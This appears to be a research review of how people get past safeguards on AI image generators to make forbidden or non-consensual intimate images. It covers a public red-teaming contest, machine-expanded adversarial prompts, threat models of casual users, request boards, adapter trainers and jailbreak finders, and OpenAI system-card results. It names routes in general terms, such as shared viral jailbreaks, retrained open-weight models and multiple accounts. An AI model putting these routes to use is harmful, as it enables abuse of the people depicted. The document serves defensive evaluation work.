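Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest, falls between automated tests and ordinary misuse. In its first round, from July to October 2023, volunteers looked for prompts that seemed safe but produced unsafe pictures (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, *Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024). For each prompt, the website showed up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without revealing which model made each one. Participants could revise the prompt as often as they liked, then submit a harmful picture and answer questions about it.

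Five professional raters checked each submission. Participants earned more points when the raters judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, and they earned a bonus for finding varied failures. The organisers also offered a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop, and they recruited mainly among academics. These incentives encourage people to look for many kinds of failure, while someone who wants a fake of a particular person has no reason to explore.

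214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 prompt-picture pairs. The website also saved unsuccessful attempts. Participants tried about 12,000 different prompts and submitted pictures for 1,240, or roughly one in ten. This only approximates their success rate, because participants did not have to submit every harmful picture they found, and the raters rejected some of those they submitted.

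The median participant tried seven prompts, which could produce up to 84 pictures, while one person tried about 7,161 prompts and supplied 37% of the submissions. The researchers analysed only a random sample of that person's entries so they wouldn't dominate the results. A few users also posted much of the material on the 4chan request board, so a test based on a typical participant would miss the people who try hardest.

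Participants said they had used "no concrete attack" in 50% of their submissions, which suggests that ordinary wording can be enough to get past safeguards. But participants chose that label for 754 prompts, while a majority of raters chose it for only 342. In nearly half of the submissions, fewer than three of the five raters considered the prompt safe, so people could often recognise an intention that the writer had hoped to hide.

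In this sample, checking the picture worked much better than checking the text. Image classifiers missed 14% of the pictures that the raters had not cleared as safe, while a set of proprietary text classifiers missed 69% of the prompts that the raters had not cleared. Participants had selected the examples to expose failures, so these rates would not apply to ordinary traffic.

The contest's results also depended on who judged the submissions. Participants labelled 821 as sexually explicit, and a majority of raters used that label for 769. Participants labelled 407 as stereotypes or bias, but a majority of raters did so for only three. Quaye and colleagues attribute the disagreement to people's different backgrounds and experiences. Changing the judge is therefore more likely to change an attack success rate for stereotypes than one for nudity.

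### Extending human prompts by machine

Contests are slow and produce few prompts. Adversarial Nibbler accounts for only 924 of the 119,561 prompts that Bavalatti and colleagues reviewed, compared with about 5,500 from automated attacks. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the variety of human ideas with the number of prompts that software can generate.

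After four rounds, the contest had gathered 3,748 different prompts. The researchers selected 1,000 of them, divided equally among bias, hate, sexual content and violence. Four language models wrote variations using contestants' strategies, and software picked dissimilar ones. This produced 27,650 new prompts, slightly fewer than planned because the models refused some requests. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, while the contest had taken months.

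The researchers then made one picture per prompt with each of five image models, or more than 138,000 in total. Three automatic judges gave these shares of unsafe pictures:

| Judge | Human prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 41.1% | 30.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 15.4% | 36.3% |
| Q16, a broader classifier | 18.4% | 11.7% |

The paper describes the two sets of prompts as comparably successful. Their averages across the three judges are close, at 25% and 26%, but the judges disagree about which set is more effective. The comparison also favours the human prompts, because their figures come from pictures that contestants had picked out as harmful, while the researchers included every picture from the machine-written prompts. The machine-written prompts may therefore be more effective than the table suggests.

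The scores are also weak evidence that a prompt produced the intended kind of harm. NudeNet flagged 36% of the pictures from expanded sexual prompts, but also 31% of those from hate prompts and 31% of those from bias prompts. Some of the flagged hate and bias pictures may have contained unexpected nudity, and others may have been false alarms. Either way, many of the recorded successes would not have given an attacker the specific content they wanted.

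The clearest gain was in geographical variety. The number of different places mentioned rose from 58 to 535. The researchers also measured Shannon entropy, which is higher when a set mentions more places and spreads its mentions more evenly:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to place i. The entropy rose from 5.28 to 7.48, equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to about 179. Part of this increase comes from the design, since the new set was almost 28 times larger and one strategy was to vary the location.

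Prompts with more varied places help a developer find stereotypes about countries that the contestants did not think of. This variety matters less for NCII, where users vary the person and the act and usually have no interest in how a model depicts different countries. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the language models may reproduce stereotypes of their own, and they did not release the expanded prompts because people could use them to make harmful images.

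### Laboratory tests and the public record compared

The table summarises the usual pattern in each setting. Individual tests and users differ.

| | Automated academic tests | Public contest | Users in the community record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any picture the judge counts as forbidden | Many different unexpected failures | A particular picture, often of a particular person |
| Access | Full or query-only access to a fixed model | Prompts and pictures only | A hosted service, a downloaded model or another user |
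| Skill | Programming and machine learning | Creative writing | From none to training adapters |
| Route | Altering the prompt, sometimes the generation process | Rewriting prompts by hand | Plain requests, jailbreaks, photographs, adapters or commissions |
| Target | Broad categories, most often nudity | Sexual, violent, hateful and stereotyped pictures | Mostly sexual pictures, many of real people |
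| Persistence | A limit set in advance | Usually a few prompts, occasionally thousands | Retrying, changing tools, asking again or giving up |
| Measure of success | A classifier's label | Ratings by people | Whether the picture satisfies the person who wanted it |

In both settings, getting a forbidden picture does not always require an elaborate attack. Contest participants reported no deliberate method in half of their submissions, and in Mwende's account of WIRED's tests, basic requests were enough to produce the bikini edits.

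They also agree that fixes often leave a workaround, as Mindgard reported about ChatGPT. Progress can be slow even when the failures are public. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, repeated a test of fake election images on six generators. Only one company had made real safety improvements between spring and October. Community studies contain little about political fakes, so tests like this cover a harm that the sexual material on request boards doesn't show.

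Academic red-teaming differs from what users do mainly in what an attacker may change. Most academic tests keep the safeguarded model fixed and vary only the input, whereas a user with an open-weight model can add an adapter, choose a different version or undo the safeguard. Hu and colleagues applied their defence to five other models, including some that people had made by altering Stable Diffusion. This shows that a developer can protect such models, but they did not test whether the protection survives when a user alters them again.

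A second gap is that the prompt sets in these defence papers contain only text, while many requests for NCII begin with a picture of the target. The judges also detect nudity or other unsafe content but do not check whether the face matches the target's. An explicit picture of an invented person would count as a successful attack, even though the requester would reject it. A suggestive edit of a real colleague might count as a failed attack because it contains no nudity.

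Many users rely on a website or another person instead of attacking the system themselves. According to an article from USENIX, a computing research association, "nudify" websites require neither technical skill nor much computing power, and some claim to have sold nudified pictures since 2018. On the 4chan board, requesters left the work to other users. To test this route, academic researchers would have to measure how easily a person can find a willing provider and what happens when a provider leaves.

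Reusing another person's discovery also reduces the average number of attempts a successful attack takes. Suppose someone needs 500 attempts to find a jailbreak, and 1,000 other people then use it successfully on their first try. The group has made 1,500 attempts for 1,001 successes, or about 1.5 attempts per success. A test in which every attacker starts from scratch would record 500 attempts per success, making the safeguard look much stronger than it is against people who share prompts. The method works only until the provider blocks it, so the average depends on how quickly people share it and how quickly the provider responds.

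Users and professional testers also pick up discoveries from each other. According to Malwarebytes, Mindgard's 2026 ChatGPT test used a modified version of a prompt that had already gone viral. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees described a discovery passing the other way, from a paid tester to a hobbyist community. Knowing whether a method came from a laboratory or a forum therefore does little to predict who will use it later.

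### The case against sophisticated attackers

Security researchers were debating whether academic attacks resemble real ones long before most of these studies. The best-known argument that they often don't is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). A gradient describes how a small change to each number in a model's input would change its output. Many academic attacks use gradients to find an effective change, which normally requires access to the model's files.

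Apruzzese and colleagues, who included researchers at Meta and the Norton Research Group, argue that abundant evidence from practice shows attackers using simple tactics rather than computing gradients. Their supporting material, published online, includes 100 phishing pages that evaded detection and entries from a 2021 contest in evading anti-phishing systems. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on this point for intrusion detection, and adds that outsiders lack the access such attacks require.

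The argument transfers only partly to image generators. People who break into networks rarely publish their methods, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. Users of open-weight image models also have full access to the model, unlike most intruders. But they seldom need gradients to find a prompt that gets past a safeguard, because they can choose a model that produces what they want.

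Community members who train adapters are an exception, because they do compute gradients, which determine how training adjusts the adapter's numbers. The software computes them automatically, and the user may never have heard the term "gradient". These users apply the mathematics that Apruzzese and colleagues associate with academic attacks, but they use it to change the model rather than to disguise a request.

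In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared academic assumptions with working systems. They asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry what outsiders could see or change in those systems. The survey covered many kinds of systems, so the results do not describe image generators in particular.

Evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a model misjudges it, were possible with full access in 4.1% of cases. Without the requirement that an outsider could obtain the model, the figure rose to 34.6%. Of the 11 query-only attack papers in the comparison, 8 needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and about 16% allowed an unlimited number.

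Those attacks are still relevant because they also work on any system that allows more queries. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries (the sum of the responses for the higher limits). Grosse and colleagues conclude that academic work often makes assumptions that are too generous to the attacker, but also that the assumptions behind all six types of attack they studied hold in some real systems. They explicitly do not dismiss the earlier research.

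Image generators fall mostly at the two ends of this range. A public hosted service lets strangers send prompts and see the results, up to their account limits, so query-only tests are realistic if they respect those limits. An open-weight model gives strangers full access, so tests that assume full access are realistic, while tests that let the attacker change only the prompt are too restrictive.

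### Why researchers still test the worst case

Defenders of demanding tests reply that a safeguard can survive every attack so far only because nobody has tried the right one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) is the standard example. Its stronger tests broke seven of nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted. A developer who learns of such a weakness before release still has time to repair it, which matters most for open-weight models because they cannot be recalled.

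Difficult methods can also become easy to use. Hu and colleagues ran three automated attacks with public code and default settings, which takes much less skill than inventing them. Adapters began as a research method, and hobbyists now train them at home. Users may therefore be able to do more than current forum posts show once somebody packages a method for them.

Commercial filters still fail academic red-teaming tests. *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) reported in October that newer models appeared even more vulnerable than older ones.

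A method will spread only if it gives users something they can't get more easily elsewhere, which is probably why jailbreaks were rare on the 4chan board. Automated attacks on prompt filters would become more attractive if hosted generators became much better than the models people can download, or if downloadable models became harder to alter. Researchers could watch for this by recording which tools forum users share each month and testing them in the lab on current services.

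## What the evidence implies for threat models

A developer needs a threat model to decide which tools and attacks to test. The model states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know, can do and can spend. Security researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal. Grosse and colleagues add cost, because people attack a system only if they expect to gain more than they spend, and companies pay for a defence only if it costs less than the damage it will probably prevent. For someone who wants a forbidden picture, the cost includes time, money, the effort of learning a tool and the risk of punishment.

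### Four attackers

The people in the community record differ so much in skill and motive that a single attacker can't represent them. The table describes four.

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Budget | Safeguards that could reach them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | A quick edit, often of someone they know or see online | A popular hosted service | A few tries, little or no money | Context-aware checks, warnings, cautious default settings |
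| Requester without skill | A particular picture of a particular person | A photograph and a request board, or a "nudify" app | One post or a few dollars | Moderation or closure of boards, removal of apps |
| Skilled provider | Reputation, money or personal interest | Open-weight models and adapters | Hours or days of work, a suitable computer | Training-data choices, hub moderation, criminal law |
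| Jailbreak finder | Solving a puzzle, status or pay | A hosted service, sometimes through several accounts | Hundreds of tries or more | Fast repairs, account-level detection |

The budgets are rough estimates. The one for the casual user is the least certain, because people who give up after a few refusals rarely post about it.

Most academic tests simulate an attacker much like someone who discovers jailbreaks. These tests can reveal a weakness, but to predict how many people will exploit it, a developer also has to know how methods spread and what other options those people have.

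### How sharing lowers the cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new workaround takes 200 tries to find and then works 30% of the time for anyone who copies it. If N users each want one picture, the total number of tries is:

with sharing: D + (N − 1) / r

without sharing: N × D

D is the number of tries it takes to find the workaround, and r is the chance that it works on each later try. For 1,000 users, sharing reduces the total from 200,000 tries to about 3,530.

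Once someone has posted the workaround, each new user needs only 3.3 tries on average, however hard it was to find. What matters to these users is whether a working method exists on the day they look for one. If a provider takes L days to repair each workaround, and finders then need F days to discover the next, the share of time with a working method is:

L / (L + F)

| Days to find a workaround | Days until repair | Share of time that one works |
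|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 75% |
| 20 | 30 | 60% |
| 10 | 15 | 60% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% |

Halving the repair time therefore helps as much as doubling the time needed to find a workaround. Faster repairs may also be easier to achieve, especially because some finders enjoy harder puzzles and will spend more time on them. The calculation assumes that finders have only one method at a time. If they keep several in reserve, repairing one will help less.

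A provider can also reduce r. If its repairs cover close variants, so that a copied method works only 3% of the time, the same 1,000 users need about 33,500 tries, or more than 30 each on average. Many casual users would give up long before that.

### Users take the cheapest route

People can get images without using a hosted service, and they can be expected to choose whichever method is easiest. Making the service harder to misuse therefore increases the effort they need only until another method becomes easier.

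Suppose a forbidden edit takes ten minutes on a hosted service, one hour through a request board and ten hours with a downloaded model. Of 1,000 people who want such a picture, 600 would spend up to half an hour, 300 up to three hours and 100 up to 20 hours. If better safeguards raise the time on the hosted service to five hours, the first 600 give up and the other 400 turn to the board. If the board then closes, another 300 give up. The last 100 return to the hosted service, because five hours is still less than the ten needed with a downloaded model.

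The order of events also matters. If the board had closed while the hosted service still took ten minutes, nobody would have given up. A researcher who studied only that closure would conclude that closing boards is useless, even though it prevents 300 pictures once the hosted service is safer.

Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that people had abandoned Stable Diffusion 2 because it could not make sexual images. Version 1 remained free to download, so filtering version 2's training data may have changed which model people used without greatly reducing the number of such images they made.

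"Nudify" websites are another cheap alternative. Kamachee and colleagues cite Graphika's count of over 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic NCII in September 2023. A company's improved filters will prevent more harm if app stores, search engines and payment companies also make these sites harder to reach.

The easiest way to make a fake also depends on the target. Safeguards on photo editors matter more for private people than for celebrities, because existing fakes and adapters of celebrities are easier to find.

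### What developers should measure

Developers should measure how long workarounds last as well as how hard they are to find. They should count from when somebody first posts a method in public, even if they learn of it later. A developer that counts only from the first formal report has no incentive to look for methods already in circulation. Developers should publish the longest times as well as the average, because an average can hide a few very slow repairs.

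After engineers repair a safeguard, testers should rerun the original prompts, along with variants they prepared beforehand and kept from the engineers. The engineers then can't pass the test by blocking only the examples they know. The test could also check claims like Mindgard's that small changes to a prompt still defeated OpenAI's repair.

Testing photo editing requires photographs of adults who have consented to the particular test, as the Reuters reporters did when they tried Grok. A larger test could recruit volunteers of different ages, sexes, skin colours and styles of dress, and include plain requests that don't mention consent. Judges would record whether each edited picture broke the rules and whether the person was still recognisable. Volunteers would need the right to withdraw and a guarantee that the team would delete the pictures.

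This method can't show how well a service protects children. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law forbids red-teaming with child sexual abuse material, even if it is simulated. Developers have to use harmless stand-ins, as Creţu and colleagues did, or test classifiers with organisations legally allowed to hold the images. OpenAI has backed a New York bill that would give responsible testing and reporting clearer legal protection.

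Developers of open-weight models should report how many examples, hours and dollars it takes to retrain a model to produce the forbidden content. They should also test the model with popular adapters, since these may let a user restore the content without any training.

A service that refused everything would score very well on all these measures, so developers also need to count wrongful refusals. A useful test would include medical pictures, art with nudity where the rules allow it, and ordinary edits people make to photographs of themselves. It should also compare similar requests about men and women, given the differences Taylor and colleagues found in DALL·E 3.

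### What OpenAI's system cards test

Two system cards from 2026 show how much of this OpenAI reports. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test with 3,112 prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke forbidden pictures. The test compares the standard mode with a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before drawing. OpenAI ran prompts more than once in thinking mode because the first run produced too few forbidden pictures to measure the filters.

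| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of these that the image check detected | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that the prompt check detected | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that at least one check detected | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures that passed both, out of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

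The filters missed a larger share of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode than in standard mode, but the final rates were almost equal because the model had turned more of the requests into harmless pictures. A developer who looked only at the filters would have ranked the two modes wrongly. The prompt check was also worth keeping, since in standard mode it caught 60 of the 87 forbidden pictures that the image check missed.

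The September card for Images 2.5 includes Images 2.0 as a baseline. For Images 2.0, 1.64% of the prompts led to a forbidden picture that a user would have seen, almost twice the rate in the April card. Different prompts and grading probably explain much of the increase, so readers can't track progress by comparing headline figures from successive cards.

In the September test, the main version of Images 2.5 scored 1.09% and a second version, Flare, scored 1.41%. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference from Images 2.0 on this measure. For sexual prompts, the failure rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52% with the main version. Those percentages would fit a drop from four failures to one in a set of 193 prompts, which would be too few failures to establish an improvement.

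Neither card gives repair times, results for old jailbreaks after a patch, or a success rate on volunteers' photographs. The September card groups compromising pictures of real people with religious figures, jailbreak attempts and image-based requests under "Other", so readers can't tell how well the system handles the edits that appear most often in the community record. The two cards also give no figure for wrongful refusals, which OpenAI did measure for its 2025 image generator. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a later card for Images 2.6, released in November, so the company's practice may have changed.

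Developers of open-weight models often publish less. Of the ten video model families that Kamachee and colleagues reviewed, only Cosmos came with a published account of red-teaming for sexual content. The researchers point out that a company that discloses its tests can attract criticism that a silent competitor avoids. If one company published a repair time of 40 days, readers might judge it more harshly than a rival that published nothing.

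The law can change this incentive. Arkansas passed an act in April 2025 that lets its attorney general sue the developer of a generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. A developer facing such a suit would benefit if it had measured how well its safeguards worked. Regulators could also require every large provider to publish the same measurements, so that no company suffers for publishing first.

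### Matching defences to attackers

Context-aware checks assess the whole request, including the conversation and any uploaded photograph. They are best suited to stopping casual users, who tend to make plain requests and have little reason to keep trying. A test of OpenAI's thinking mode offers some evidence that a system makes fewer forbidden pictures when it understands requests better, but the test did not isolate the effect of context.

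In Qi and colleagues' experiments, SafeGuider stopped most attacks while still producing an image for every harmless prompt. It also tries to turn an unsafe prompt into a safe picture, which is less frustrating than a refusal for someone who worded a request carelessly. But it analyses only the text, so it would miss many harmful photo edits.

A service that uses more context has to analyse more of its users' private material. OpenAI says its experts review content for child abuse only after a classifier flags it. That limits how much people see, but software still examines the rest. More context can also cause new errors, such as when an earlier conversation about sexual health makes a harmless request look suspicious.

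Account-level detection is better suited to catching jailbreak finders, because hundreds of failed attempts form a pattern that can't be seen in any single prompt. Even short suspensions could slow them down. If a service paused an account for 24 hours after every ten blocked attempts, 200 attempts would take almost three weeks on one account, although someone with 20 accounts could make them all in a day.

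OpenAI now uses pauses of this length in ChatGPT for people who look for child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), based on the company's announcement, describes a warning that explains the consequences and directs the user to help. OpenAI deletes the conversation, and repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. These measures could influence a casual user before they form a habit, but OpenAI announced them in November 2026, so there is little evidence yet of their effect.

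Evidence that bans work is also limited. OpenAI acknowledges that some banned users open new accounts and has investigators who look for them, but it does not publish how many return. Stricter identity checks would make returning harder, but would also take anonymity away from everyone else. Account monitoring can also punish artists who reword refused prompts for lawful work.

Training-data choices affect skilled providers, who can switch off filters but have to spend time and money teaching a model what its training data left out. The best evidence that this matters is the small number of adult variants of Stable Diffusion 2, though that may be partly because users could return to an older version. Filtering training data also makes a model less useful for lawful adult art.

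Sharing weakens this defence as well, because one provider can pass a retrained model to everyone else. The closest substitute for a repair is for model-sharing hubs to remove such models. A hub can slow a model's spread by testing it before publication, when other sites have not yet copied it.

Screening models by file name can only be a first step. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with NCII and child abuse imagery, and found more than 29,000 models. Many may have had an innocent purpose, so removing them all would punish lawful creators. Testing what each model can generate takes computing power, and testing for child abuse imagery may be illegal.

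Hosted services can screen uploaded photographs too. According to OpenAI's announcement, its new classifier for child sexual abuse material would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Reviewers at fal, which tested the classifier early, confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse images. At another company, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

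These figures support using the classifier to select images for human review, but not to punish people automatically, since more than a quarter of fal's high-confidence flags were not confirmed as new abuse images. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations can use the classifier for free if they have a way to review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Small services can afford the software, but they still need people willing to look at disturbing material.

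The average results also hide a serious difference between racial groups. In the model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier, the main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. If the test images resemble real cases, the classifier would miss Black victims at least two and a half times as often as children from other groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and argues that OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the figures and should now find the cause. Other developers' classifiers may have the same problem, but outsiders can't tell without comparable figures.

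Upload screening does much less against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults, because users usually start from ordinary photographs, which classifiers for abuse images aren't designed to flag.

Providers that monitor public forums learn about workarounds sooner and can see which apps and boards requesters use. In the Taylor Swift case, Microsoft changed its tool within days of journalists tracing the pictures to a chat group. That suggests outside observation can speed up repairs, although one well-publicised case doesn't show how fast a provider responds to an obscure post. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange warning signs of child sexual exploitation.

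Forum monitoring can easily become surveillance of people who criticise filters or discuss them lawfully. A provider can limit this by collecting the methods people post and deleting their usernames unless there is evidence of a crime. Monitoring will still miss private groups, and obvious monitoring may push more people into them.

### New attacks and open-weight models

A threat model based on past behaviour can miss what comes next, as happened with Grok. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues compared its video generator with open-weight models in Reddit communities. Grok's share of adult search results was 0.58 times its share of other results, while the ratio for Wan was 1.39. On those figures, Grok would have seemed a secondary concern. By early January, Grok's image editor was producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

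The drop in effort would have been a better warning. X was about to put an edit button on strangers' photographs, which would make such edits almost effortless. The company could have predicted that more people would misuse the editor, even without knowing what they would ask for. A developer should therefore revise its threat model whenever a new feature makes forbidden pictures much easier or cheaper to produce, better in quality, or easier to share.

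Some attacks will still surprise developers, so they also need to test for attacks that no user has tried. Kamachee and colleagues recommend staged releases as well, but acknowledge that these are harder for small developers and academics than for large companies.

Safeguards on hosted services matter even though people can download models that have none. Open-weight image generators had been available for more than three years when X added its edit button. If those generators had already satisfied everyone who wanted sexualised pictures of other people, the button would have made little difference.

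The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate implies that Grok made roughly 270,000 sexualised images a day. On the 4chan board, where open-weight models were common, Cui and colleagues found about 590 sexual fakes a day. The Center used a much broader definition, but even if only one in a hundred of Grok's images were comparable to those fakes, Grok would have made more than four times as many a day as users posted on the board.

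People share such images in many places besides the board, and publicity from Elon Musk increased Grok's numbers. Still, revealing pictures became much rarer on Grok's public account after X restricted it, even though the open-weight alternatives had not changed. Some users may have moved to those alternatives or to Grok's separate app, but nobody has measured how many.

Large services also make so many pictures that rare failures add up. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports a total of 4 billion images a week across the company's products. If one in a million were a forbidden picture that got past the safeguards, that would be 4,000 a week. Better filters could prevent many of these, since a casual user who is refused may not bother to install a model. They would not stop a skilled provider who already runs one at home.
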